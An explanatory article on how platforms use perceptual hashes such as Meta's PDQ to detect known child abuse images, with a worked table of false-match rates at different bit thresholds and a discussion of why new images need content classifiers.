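Many online platforms use perceptual hashes to find copies of known child abuse images. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from a picture's broad visual pattern. It changes only a little when someone saves the picture at a different quality, while an ordinary file hash changes completely. The platform compares each upload's code with a list of codes for known images and reports a match if the upload's code differs from one on the list by no more than a set number of bits.

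Raising that number lets the system recognise copies that have been edited more heavily, but it also makes unrelated pictures more likely to match. The effect can be calculated easily for an idealised 256-bit hash, the length Meta's open-source PDQ system uses. If unrelated pictures had random hashes, any two hashes would differ in 128 bits on average. The table assumes that a billion unrelated uploads are each compared with a list of a million known images, giving 10¹⁵ comparisons.

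| Bits allowed to differ | Chance that two unrelated codes match | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | about 10⁻³⁷ | practically none |
| 64 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 0.2 |
| 80 | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 900,000 |

In this model, raising the tolerance from 31 to 64 bits adds almost no false matches, but raising it to 80 adds a great many. The system can therefore tolerate more edits, up to a point, and still tell pictures apart, as Yang and colleagues' formula for well-separated classes would suggest.

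Real codes are less well separated, because pictures often share a layout, such as a face against a plain wall. False matches would start at lower thresholds than in the table. A hash also discards fine detail to make its codes stable, so two pictures that differ only in that detail can get the same code. No threshold can separate them, so a person has to look at them.

Hash matching is easier than judging harm because it only has to detect copies of pictures that people have already judged. A newly made abuse image has no hash on the list of known images, so the system will almost certainly miss it. To find new images, a platform needs a classifier that evaluates their content. Harmless family or medical photographs may lie much closer to that classifier's boundary than the hashes of unrelated pictures lie to a known image's hash.
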